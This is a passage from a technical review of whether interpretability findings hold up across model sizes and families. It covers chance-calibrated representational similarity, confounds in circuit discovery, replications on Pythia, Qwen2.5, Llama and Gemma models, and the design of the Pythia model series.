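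To bound the expected maximum of $M$ chance scores, suppose each has mean $\mu$ and exceeds it by $t$ with probability at most $e^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ measures the scores' spread. The probability that at least one score exceeds $\mu$ by $t$ is then at most $Me^{-t^2/2\sigma^2}$. This bound stays above 1 until $t$ reaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln M}$, then falls quickly. The expected maximum is therefore at most $\mu + c\,\sigma\sqrt{\ln M}$ for some constant $c$, whether or not the scores are independent.

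Going from 144 pairs to 1,024 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by 18%, from 2.23 to 2.63. An approximation for independent, normally distributed scores puts the expected maximum about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for 144 pairs and 3.1 for 1,024. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real gap is probably smaller. The gap also shrinks as the researcher adds inputs, because chance scores then vary less. Width seems to be a bigger problem than the number of pairs, because it changes the average chance score.

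### Calibration by permutation

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring what the same two models would score if their inputs did not correspond:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers on the real data and take the maximum, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs for the second model, with the same shuffle at every layer. Its activations for a photo of a dog might now sit beside the first model's activations for a sentence about a bridge. Both models keep their widths, depths and variances and lose only the correspondence.
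3. Recompute every pair of layers and take the maximum again. Repeat this at least 200 times with new shuffles.
4. Sort $T_{\text{obs}}$ and the shuffled maxima in one list, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
5. Report $\max\!\left(0, \frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$, which is 0 for anything up to the threshold and 1 for a perfect match.

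If a narrow pair of models and a wide pair both have a raw similarity score of 0.35, with thresholds of 0.08 and 0.30, their calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.07, because nearly all of the wide pair's similarity was chance.

Taking the maximum inside the loop matters because, in simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then picking the best left the depth effect in place. The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable, which isn't true of the hundreds of prompts that circuit researchers often write from a few templates. They would have to shuffle within each template, or the models could score above chance just by telling the templates apart.

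### From the Platonic hypothesis to the Aristotelian one

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that networks' representations become more alike as the networks scale, even between image and text models, because they all approach a shared statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis is right, this convergence would make claims that internal mechanisms persist with scale more plausible from the start.

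Gröger and colleagues retested the hypothesis on 1,024 images with matching text and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. In some pairings, the vectors had eight times as many dimensions as there were inputs. The team correlated each similarity score with the language model's capability rank, before and after calibration.

| Measure | What has to match | Correlation before | Correlation after |
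|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Overall geometry | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an analytical bias correction | Overall geometry | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall geometry, after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours ($k = 10$) | Which inputs are close together | 0.85 | 0.84 |

All 204 pairings still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, so the models do share something. The increase with capability mostly went away, but only for the global measures. The paper's phrase, "largely disappears", fits the second row better than the first, where a correlation of 0.45 remains. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, on which networks converge on shared neighbourhoods (which items are near which) but not on the distances.

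Holmström and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the measures while studying a different problem, transfer between languages. They scored how similarly each model represents different languages, then fine-tuned the models on English tasks and tested them in other languages. CKA gave BLOOM-560M a score of 0.66 and Qwen3-8B a score of 0.63, although Qwen3-8B transferred far better. A neighbourhood measure gave them 0.25 and 0.63. Across all 21 models, the neighbourhood measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer, and the association remained after controlling for model size and family. They attribute the disagreement between measures to anisotropy, the tendency of activation vectors to crowd into a narrow cone, which makes any two of them look similar.

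The neighbourhood trend remains after correcting for chance, but it is still confounded by differences between model families. The language models in the retest came from three families with different training data, and ranking them by capability does not isolate size. A shared neighbourhood also does not establish a shared mechanism, because two models could group the same inputs together through different computations.

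### How the settings of a circuit search interact with size

Circuit searches also produce artefacts, most obviously through the cutoff for inclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC, a search algorithm that treats attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and the connections between them as edges. ACDC replaces the activation an edge carries with the one from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the edge if the model's output changes by less than the cutoff. Changing the cutoff by a factor of 2.5, one step on the paper's grid, changed the circuit's size by a factor of two to three.

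A fixed cutoff can also make a mechanism appear to change when the same work is only spread across more heads, and different cutoffs can show opposite trends. Suppose that four heads in a small model each contribute 0.25 to a behaviour, and that twenty heads in a large model do the same job and contribute 0.05 each. If we keep every head that contributes at least 0.1, the circuit shrinks from four heads to none, but if we keep the fewest heads that recover 80% of the behaviour (a faithfulness threshold), it grows from four heads to sixteen.

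Larger models also have more components to test, so more will pass by chance. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024. If a researcher tests each head at the 5% level without correction, about 7 heads will pass by chance in the first model and 51 in the second. Standard corrections help, but which components are significant can still depend on the choice of prompts. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, tested 42 components of Qwen3.6-27B four times, changing only which prompts supplied the activations to patch in. After correction for multiple tests, 21, 19, 15 and 23 components were significant, but only 14 were significant all four times. Another twelve were significant in some tests but not others, and ten of these were individual heads with tiny effects.

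The scale used to score a mechanism can change the layer where it appears strongest. Mazaheri measured how strongly a layer represents a concept by the concept's percentile rank among 248,320 vocabulary tokens. First and twenty-fifth place differ by only 0.0001 on this scale, so strong representations all look equally strong. The effect of interest peaked at layer 26 by percentile, but at layer 41 on a logarithmic scale, which separates the top ranks. A claim that a mechanism sits at the same relative depth in two models could therefore depend on the choice of scale.

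### Circuits are consistent or specific, seldom both

A circuit that passes the usual ablation tests may still describe one task poorly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested two further properties. A circuit is consistent if the same parts matter for every example of the task, and specific if removing it hurts performance on that task more than removing another task's circuit would.

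They studied six tasks, including addition, IOI and school science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the parts of the model with two fast approximations of activation patching, called EAP-IG and RelP, and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that were in the top 10% for at least half of the examples. They did this once with whole attention heads and MLP blocks as the parts, and once with the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

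| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers (EAP-IG / RelP) | 88.6% / 78.4% | 3.9% / 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's (EAP-IG / RelP) | 0.7 / 5.4 points | 29.4 / 26.8 points |

Component circuits recur from example to example because they consist largely of components that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Neuron circuits are specific to their task, but few of the same neurons recur from example to example. Both patterns have exceptions. Components that appeared only in the addition circuit mattered mainly for addition, and removing the neuron circuit for IOI did not change accuracy on IOI.

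The standard evidence for a persistence claim is that a small and a large model have similar component circuits. These results make that evidence look weak, because the match might consist of general-purpose MLP blocks that a search would find in both models for any task. A better test would be whether the large model's IOI circuit resembles the small model's IOI circuit more than the small model's addition circuit. The circuits would have to come from the same search method, because EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

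The number of components kept and the length of training also vary between models. Keeping the top 10% leaves about 23 of 234 components in Gemma 2 2B and 119 of 1,188 in Qwen3-4B. Across OLMo-2-1B's released training checkpoints, consistency was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and declined afterwards. Training length alone could therefore make one model's circuits look less stable than another's.

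### Different circuits, same computation

Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs and kept the task fixed. They gave each model a sequence of unrelated words, then repeated the first five, and the model had to produce the word that had followed them the first time. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture. They extracted 75 circuits, using five Pythia models, five kinds of input and three independent samples of each kind.

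The average overlap between two circuits from the same model and the same band fell from 0.79 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.39 in the 1.4-billion-parameter one. Each circuit still did about as well on another sample's test data as on its own, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.02, so the lower overlap may not mean that the mechanism becomes less stable as models grow. Most likely, larger models have more interchangeable routes for the same computation, and the search picks among them almost arbitrarily.

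Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, which could suggest separate mechanisms for rare and common words. To test this, the researchers took the core of edges found for all five bands and added the edges found for only one. The added edges helped the other bands 81 to 97% as much as their own. For models above 70 million parameters, edges found for at least three of the five bands recovered at least 99% of the accuracy the core was missing. When the researchers swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands, the answers of these larger models followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time.

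The researchers call this mismatch phantom specialisation. A test that could not detect real specialisation would give the same result, so they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, either copying from the prompt or answering from a memorised table. In these models, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. Transfer between frequency bands was imperfect. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from common words reached 72% accuracy on rarer words, while circuits from rarer words reached 92% on common ones. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject–verb agreement, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

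The result of an ablation depended on what the researchers put in place of the removed activation, and this dependence changed with model size. The table shows how much accuracy the edges specific to a band added to the core with each of two replacements.

| Replacement for removed activations | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation from a corrupted prompt | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
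| Zero | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Zeroing damages the larger models so badly that they perform near chance with or without these edges. A researcher who used only zeros would therefore wrongly conclude that the edges stop mattering somewhere between 160 and 410 million parameters.

The effect of evaluation shortcuts can also grow with model size. Many studies test a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, including connections the search rejected. Compared with keeping only the selected connections, this raised the core's accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and by 0.85 in the largest. The shortcut can therefore make an incomplete circuit in a large model look almost complete.

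Pooling models of different sizes can also produce a strong correlation that is absent, on average, within single models. Across all five models, the share of a circuit's edges that belonged to the core correlated at 0.96 with the circuit's size relative to the whole graph. Within single models, the correlation averaged 0.01. Model size accounted for 92% of the variance in how well circuits performed, and word frequency for 3%. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect the main driver is how well each model can do the task.

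### Absent mechanism or absent ability

The 70-million-parameter Pythia model copied the right word 30% of the time for rarer words and 67% for the most common ones, while every larger model scored at least 93%. A circuit from the smallest model therefore describes a computation that often fails, and its differences from the other circuits may reflect those failures. When the researchers reversed the copying rule, the model they tested scored 0%, so it had no behaviour for a circuit to explain. Li and Subramani had a similar problem when studying circuits over the course of training. OLMo-2-1B was near chance on their tasks for most of its training, so they could not say whether its early circuits mattered.

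Mazaheri gives a clear example in a model that performs well enough to seem usable. The prompt contains a table pairing four languages with symbols, followed by a short passage, and the model must give the symbol for the passage's language. To find where the model holds the language, Mazaheri replaced the residual stream at the last few tokens with the residual stream from a prompt whose passage was in another language. If the patched layer carries the language, the model should look up the new language in the original prompt's table and answer with a symbol that the other prompt didn't contain.

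In Qwen3.6-27B, which answered 92% of the unpatched prompts correctly, the patch worked at 56 to 66% of the model's depth. In gemma-4-31B, which answered 97% correctly, it worked at 60% of the depth. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered only 61% correctly and gave no usable result. At every layer where the patch changed its answers as predicted, overall accuracy fell to 34% or less, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the patch may have just disrupted the model's computation in general. At the layers where accuracy stayed above 39%, the patch had no detectable effect.

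The model that failed, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, is also the smallest of the three. It may lack the mechanism, or it may have the mechanism and fail at a later step, such as reading the table. Mazaheri rightly treats the result as a limit of the experiment, which needs a model that starts near 100%. A reader who saw only the pattern of positive and null results could wrongly conclude that the mechanism appears somewhere between 8 and 27 billion parameters.

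The best remedy would be an easier version of the task, on which all the models score near the top. Restricting the analysis to prompts that every model answers correctly takes less work but only partly solves the problem. If Llama solved some prompts and guessed among four symbols on the rest, a score of 61% would mean that it solved 48% and guessed another 13% correctly. About a fifth of its correct answers would then be lucky guesses, and the analysis would have no mechanism to find behind them.

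## Replications across model families

### Two early replications

One of the first circuit analyses of a very large model studied an ability that smaller models in the same family lacked. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) examined Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads each. They gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and looked for the components that turn a correct answer into the letter A, B, C or D. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the family's 1B and 7B models scored 25% and 26%, about chance.

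Methods developed on small models worked on this one. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each head and MLP block adds directly to the right letter's logit, and found that 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. Patching those 45 activations from one question into another recovered most of the model's accuracy. Some of these components are "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the right letter and copy it. It is less clear how they recognise the right letter. On normal questions, the researchers could compress these heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss, and the three dimensions seemed to encode "Nth item in a list". But when random capitals replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss.

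The methods carried over, but no mechanism did, because the smaller Chinchilla models did not show this behaviour. The heads attended to the labels, which contradicted a hypothesis based on induction heads in small models. Under that hypothesis, the model would copy each label onto the answer text beside it and then attend to the text of the right answer.

A model doesn't need more than 7 billion parameters to pick the letter of the right answer. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a head in Llama 3.2 1B, and another in Llama 3.2 3B, whose removal cut MMLU accuracy to near the 25% expected from guessing but left general language performance intact. Both models must have scored well above chance beforehand. This fits the view of Lieberum and colleagues that Chinchilla 7B probably failed because multiple-choice questions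 are rare in the training data, not because it was too small. But unlike Chinchilla 7B, the Llama models were instruction-tuned and derived from a larger model, so the comparison doesn't show that data made the difference.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, did start from a mechanism and look for it elsewhere. A successor head takes a token such as "Monday", "March" or "3" and raises the logit of the next item in the sequence. The test for one uses only the model's weights. For each token $t$, the researchers computed

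$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\,t),$$

where $W_E$ turns the token into a vector, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP block, $W_{OV}$ is the head's value and output matrices multiplied together, and $W_U$ converts the result into logits. A head passes on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than any other day. It counts as a successor head if it passes on more than half of the tokens in eight kinds of sequence, including numbers, months and letters.

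Gould and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models, from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The greater number of heads in larger models can't explain the result, because a head that output a random number from 1 to 200 would give the successor about once in 200 tries, far less than half the time. The three families have different training data and tokenizers, so the mechanism evidently doesn't depend on the details of either. It might still depend on the attention design, because all the models tested use multi-head attention (MHA).

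There is less evidence that successor heads do the same thing in every model. Gould and colleagues studied one head in detail, in Pythia-1.4B. Its input contains features for the last digit of an item's position, so that "2", "32", "February" and "second" share one, and the researchers saw similar features in other models. On ordinary text, predicting successors accounted for 38% of the Pythia head's reduction in prediction error, and much of the rest came from completing acronyms and predicting later items in a sequence. The breakdown might be quite different for another model's successor head. Unlike induction heads, successor heads did not form abruptly during training. Gould and colleagues claim only a "weak form of universality", which seems about right.

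### Pythia against Qwen2.5

*Architecture, Not Scale*, a 2026 paper by Sohan Venkatesh, tries to identify which difference between models matters, which neither early study did. It compares three Pythia models, which use MHA, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention (GQA). The circuits in the two families differ greatly in how concentrated they are, and the paper attributes this to the attention design.

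Venkatesh used three tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), predicting the next token in a repeated random sequence (a test of induction), and completing facts with single-token answers. For each task, Venkatesh ranked the heads and removed them one by one until performance fell by 80%. If few removals are enough, the circuit is concentrated. The table shows the number of removals for each model. The second-to-last column uses facts that the individual model knew, and the last column uses facts that all three models in its family knew.

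| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts, own set | Facts, family set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Near 1.5 billion parameters, induction took 22 ablations in the Pythia model and 6 in Qwen2.5. The family set of facts took 50 in Pythia and 1 in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh concludes that attention design predicts concentration more reliably than size does, and that large models with GQA may be easier to analyse than researchers assume.

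The two families differ in much more than attention. Pythia-1.4B trained on about 210 tokens per parameter and Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 12,000, and they used different text, tokenizers and training recipes. Venkatesh writes, "We cannot fully separate architecture from training," but calls GQA the simplest explanation and says that isolating its effect would take matched models trained with and without it. Google trained such a pair while designing Gemma 2, but reported only their benchmark scores.

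The tests for facts also differed between families. Venkatesh gave Pythia plain sentences to complete and gave Qwen2.5 a question-and-answer format. The family sets also contain different facts, 84 for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5, because Pythia's smallest model recalled so few. Pythia-6.9B took 93 ablations on its family's easy facts but only 4 on its own larger set, so changing the facts changed the count more than twentyfold with the architecture held fixed.

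The IOI figures have a different weakness, since the models barely do the task. GPT-2 small favoured the right name by 3.56 logits in Wang and colleagues' study. In Venkatesh's, Pythia-1.4B favoured it by 0.41, or odds of about 3 to 2, and the best of the six models favoured it by 1.37. An 80% loss in Pythia-1.4B is a change of a third of a logit, and Venkatesh ranked the heads using only 20 sentences each, so a difference between one ablation and two or three doesn't mean much.

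The induction result for the smallest Pythia model also looks wrong, probably because the test was flawed. The model's loss on the repeated sequences was far worse than uniform guessing would give, and Venkatesh concluded that it has no working induction heads. But Bayat Makou and colleagues found that Pythia-160M copied the right word at least 93% of the time when given a repeated list of unrelated words.

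### What one ablation removes

The larger problem is that "one head" means different things in Qwen2.5 and Pythia. In GQA, several query heads share one set of keys and values, called a KV head. According to the appendix of *Architecture, Not Scale*, ablating a KV head in Qwen2.5 disables every query head that shares it. That is six query heads in the 1.5B model and seven in the other two, whereas an ablation in Pythia disables one.

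Counting query heads in both families changes the comparison. For IOI, the single ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B counts as 6 heads, against 2 for Pythia-1.4B, so the Qwen2.5 circuit is no longer the more concentrated one. For induction, Qwen2.5's six ablations could disable up to 36 of its 336 query heads, against 22 of 384 in Pythia. For facts, the models near 1.5B still show a large difference in the direction Venkatesh claims, with 6 heads in Qwen2.5 against 36 in Pythia on each model's own set and 6 against 50 on the family set. Near 7B, the difference remains on the family set, at 7 against 93, but reverses on each model's own set, at 7 against 4.

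A KV head could still be the right unit for some purposes, such as disabling a behaviour with a single intervention. But then some of the concentration follows from the definition of GQA, because a model with 56 KV heads has fewer separate components to remove than one with 384 heads, whatever it learned in training.

The paper also gives two counts of the ablations needed to break factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table lists one, and the accompanying discussion first repeats that figure and then states that the model "requires eight ablations to break". The difference matters because Venkatesh describes a phase transition between 0.5B and 1.5B, in which factual recall collapses onto a single bottleneck in layer 0. If the table is right, the bottleneck only moved from layer 4 to layer 0. Eight fits better with the paper's claim that the smaller model has a partial backup pathway. It also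 fits the layer tests, where ablation at layer 0 reduced accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model.

### GQA does not explain where models recall facts

In a wider comparison, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 GPT, Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek models, including models from different families that share GQA. Their paper, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, used 100 factual sentences that each model completed correctly to determine whether attention or MLP blocks matter more at the last token of the subject (such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower").

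In their first test, the researchers add noise to the subject's embedding, which makes the model less likely to give the right answer. They then restore one attention or MLP output to its clean value and measure how much of the lost probability returns. The largest recovery came from early MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, but from early attention layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Both Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B use GQA, so GQA alone can't produce the Qwen2.5 pattern. The effect of attention was also more concentrated in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where it peaked sharply in the fourth layer, than in Llama, where it was spread fairly evenly over the layers, as in GPT-2 XL. Choe and colleagues measured layers rather than individual heads, so this doesn't directly contradict Venkatesh's counts, but it makes attention design a less convincing explanation for them.

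Choe and colleagues also repeated the test with single-token subjects, in case Qwen2.5's tokenizer was splitting names differently, and the pattern remained. Differences in MLP width, number of heads and vocabulary size didn't match the pattern either. They suspect a combination of design choices and training, which is plausible but doesn't identify the specific cause.

The researchers' second test complicates the finding. They restored the clean state but held either attention or the MLP at its corrupted value, which they call severing, and measured how much of the recovery was lost. The table shows the effect of severing the most influential layer of each type.

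| Model | Attention design | Largest recovery | Lost by severing attention | Lost by severing MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MHA | Early MLP | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GQA | Early MLP | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GQA | Early attention | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GQA | Early attention | 0% | 84% |

On this second test, all four models depend mainly on their MLP blocks, and Qwen2.5 depends on attention less than GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues argue that information can take other routes around a severed attention layer, so they ran a third test. They set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 predicted tokens still related to the subject. Zeroing early attention did substantial damage in Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DeepSeek model, consistent with the first test. The argument about alternative routes is reasonable,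 but the difference between families is not yet well established because it appears in the first and third tests but not the second.

The pattern has exceptions even within families. In GPT-2 Large, which uses MHA, early attention also contributed significantly to recall. Llama 3.2 3B behaved like Qwen2.5 when the researchers zeroed early attention, although the restoration test had shown no clear effect in that model.

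The DeepSeek model in the table adds little independent support because DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model on the outputs of its larger R1 model. A related DeepSeek model built on Llama showed the Llama pattern, so the pattern seems to come from the base model. The Llama 3.2 models aren't independent either, since they were pruned from Llama 3.1 8B. Counting each derived model with its base, the 17 models represent at most 11 pretraining runs from random weights, only one of which is a Llama run.

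### Heads that every task needs

Venkatesh's results hint that the layer-0 bottleneck has little to do with facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same head mattered most for both facts and IOI. In the 7B model, the top heads for the two tasks are different layer-0 query heads that share a KV head. Tracking names in a sentence has little in common with recalling the capital of France, so a component that both depend on may simply be one that the model needs for nearly everything. Li and Subramani similarly found that circuits built from whole heads and MLP blocks consist largely of parts that every task uses.

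Bair and colleagues looked for attention heads specific to mathematics, code or other skills in six tuned Llama and Qwen2.5 models. They switched off random subsets of heads, measured performance on a task each time, and used a regression to estimate each head's contribution. In five of the models, they found "universal heads" that mattered for several tasks at once, all in the first two layers. Removing one from Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 on general benchmarks, and the model began repeating itself.

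In Qwen2.5-7B, the universal head was head 3 of layer 0. Removing it lowered performance by 41 points in mathematics and 44 in code. Head 3 is in the same group of seven query heads as the top heads in Venkatesh's rankings, so ablating the KV head they share would have disabled it too. The loss of factual recall and IOI could therefore be part of general damage to the model.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Removing head 3 lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on general benchmarks by only 5 points and raised its score on swearing and rhyming prompts by 21. Disabling all seven heads might do far more harm, but Bair and colleagues removed them one at a time. As a control, Venkatesh ablated random heads in the middle layers, which did no damage. This shows that the layer-0 heads are unusually important, but not that they are important for one specific task. A better control would ablate the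 same KV head and test the model on something unrelated, such as predicting ordinary text.

Universal heads also show how related models can make a replication look stronger than it is. Bair and colleagues list three for Llama 3.1 8B: head 31 in layer 0, and heads 29 and 31 in layer 1. The same three are among the four they list for Llama 3.2 1B. Head numbers are arbitrary, so two separately trained models would rarely match this way. The 1B model almost certainly inherited these heads when Meta cut it down from the 8B model. Finding them in both models is evidence that they survived pruning and distillation, but not that they formed a second time.

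Bair and colleagues' claim about scale also doesn't hold in both families. They report that larger models localise their skills more strongly, meaning that removing the five most important heads for a task does more damage. In Llama, the loss in mathematics rose from 23 points at 1B to 41 at both 3B and 8B, and a reader with only the Llama results might have accepted the trend. In Qwen2.5, the loss was 32 points at 3B, 61 at 7B and 23 at 14B, and for code the smallest model lost the most.

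### A scale pattern that appears in a second family

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern that did recur. An agent memory system stores facts from a user's conversations so that a language model can use them later. The paper mainly studies mem0, which calls the model for three operations. Write extracts facts from a conversation, Manage decides whether to add a new fact or to update, delete or leave a stored one, and Read answers a question from the stored facts.

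The researchers found the circuit for each operation using transcoders, which replace each MLP block with a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. They then set the ten most recurrent features in a circuit to zero and measured the change in the probability of the model's preferred next token. The table shows how much this change differed from the effect of setting random features in the same layers to zero.

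| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In the smallest Qwen3 model, only Manage has a detectable circuit. By 4B, all three operations have one, and Write and Read share a cluster of features near the end of the network. Gemma 3 shows the same order between 1B and 4B, and the same shared late cluster. Mao and colleagues call this "control before content" because circuits for deciding what to do with a fact become detectable at a smaller model size than circuits for handling the fact itself.

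The second family helps more here than it would for a claim about whether a mechanism is present, because each family provides its own comparison of sizes and the confounders differ. Gemma 3 4B trained on twice as many tokens as the 1B model, but every Qwen3 size trained on about 36 trillion, so extra training text can't explain the change in both families. Nor can a vision encoder, which Gemma's 4B model has and its 1B model lacks, because neither Qwen3 model has one. Distillation doesn't separate the small models from the 4B ones in either family, since Google distilled both Gemma sizes and the Qwen team distilled both tuned Qwen3 models. The remaining candidates for a shared cause are the properties that grow in both families, mainly parameter count, width and depth (from 28 to 36 layers in Qwen3 and from 26 to 34 in Gemma). The change could still have a separate cause in each family.

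The replication in a second family used the same method, however, so it had the same weaknesses. The tracing holds attention patterns fixed and covers only MLP features, although attention heads typically do the copying when a model takes a fact from a conversation. Qwen3 0.6B does extract facts, with a recall of 54% in the full system against 84% for the 4B model, so it must have some way of extracting them that the ten features don't capture.

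The limit of ten features may also hide a circuit that is spread across more than ten. When Mao and colleagues raised the number from 10 to 100 in Qwen3 8B, the Write effect grew from 0.22 to 0.36. They report the same check for 4B and 14B but not for 0.6B, whose Write features were scattered over ten layers. If small models generally spread the circuit more widely, Gemma 3 1B would appear to lack it even if it were present.

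Comparing effect sizes between models is even riskier. The 0.6B and 14B Qwen3 models used a different kind of transcoder from the 4B and 8B models. When the researchers changed only the transcoder in Gemma 3 4B, the Write effect fell from 0.29 to 0.20 and the Read effect from 0.33 to 0.22. A change of that size can't explain the contrast between the two smallest Qwen3 models (0.697 and 0.004), but the apparent decline of Manage from 4B to 14B is much less certain.

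The order in which circuits become detectable also depends on what the prompt asks for. With a second memory system, A-MEM, Write already had a sizeable circuit in Qwen3 0.6B. The output of A-MEM's Write call begins with a list of keywords, whereas mem0's Write call produces whole sentences and its Manage call chooses among only four words. Mao and colleagues suggest that circuits become detectable earlier when the output is more constrained, and they claim the control-before-content order only for mem0. They used only mem0's prompts on Gemma 3, so they didn't test whether the A-MEM exception recurs in the second family.

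## Model series with shared training data, compared by size and checkpoint

The research group EleutherAI trained all the models in its Pythia series on the same text in the same order, so differences between sizes can't come from the data. It also published copies of each model from 154 points in training, so researchers can study when a mechanism forms as well as whether it is present at the end.

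### What Pythia holds fixed

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight use the same tokenizer and position encoding, and all trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. Each training step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and each run lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. The team saved every model before training, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps. A second version of the series trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed, so each model has a counterpart that differs mainly in its training data.

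Several other variables still change with size.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Dimensions per head | Peak learning rate | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 64 | 0.00100 | 4,300 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 64 | 0.00060 | 1,900 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 64 | 0.00030 | 730 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 256 | 0.00030 | 300 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 128 | 0.00020 | 210 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 80 | 0.00016 | 107 |
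| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 128 | 0.00012 | 43 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 128 | 0.00012 | 25 |

The parameter counts in the models' names include the embedding weights, which make up nearly three quarters of the smallest model. Biderman and colleagues recommend leaving them out when measuring size. Without them, the largest model is 600 times the size of the smallest, rather than 170 times, and tokens per parameter fall from about 15,900 in the smallest model to 26 in the largest.

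The 1B model has an unusual shape for the series. It has eight fewer layers than the 410M model and a third as many heads in total, each four times as large. If a mechanism were present at 410M and missing at 1B, the smaller number of layers would be an obvious possible explanation. To keep the number of layers and heads fixed, a researcher could compare the 410M and 1.4B models, which both have 24 layers with 16 heads each, or the 2.8B and 6.9B models, which both have 32 layers with 32 heads each. In each pair, the larger model still has a greater width and head size, and its learning rate is a quarter to a third lower.

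EleutherAI held the number of training tokens fixed. Cerebras, an AI chip company, instead fixed the ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter for its Cerebras-GPT series. This difference matters a great deal for mechanisms that form late in training.

Biderman and colleagues trained each model size once. They estimated that training with 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million in computing time. Runs with additional seeds now exist for some of the smaller sizes.

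### Four circuits in six sizes

*Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study training as well as finished models, complains that nobody usually knows whether a circuit from GPT-2 small exists in GPT-2 medium, in another seed or earlier in training. It names Tigges and colleagues as an exception. They used Pythia to follow circuits for four tasks:

- indirect object identification (IOI)
- gendered pronouns, where "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" should continue with "he"
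- greater-than, where "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32
- subject–verb agreement, where "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"

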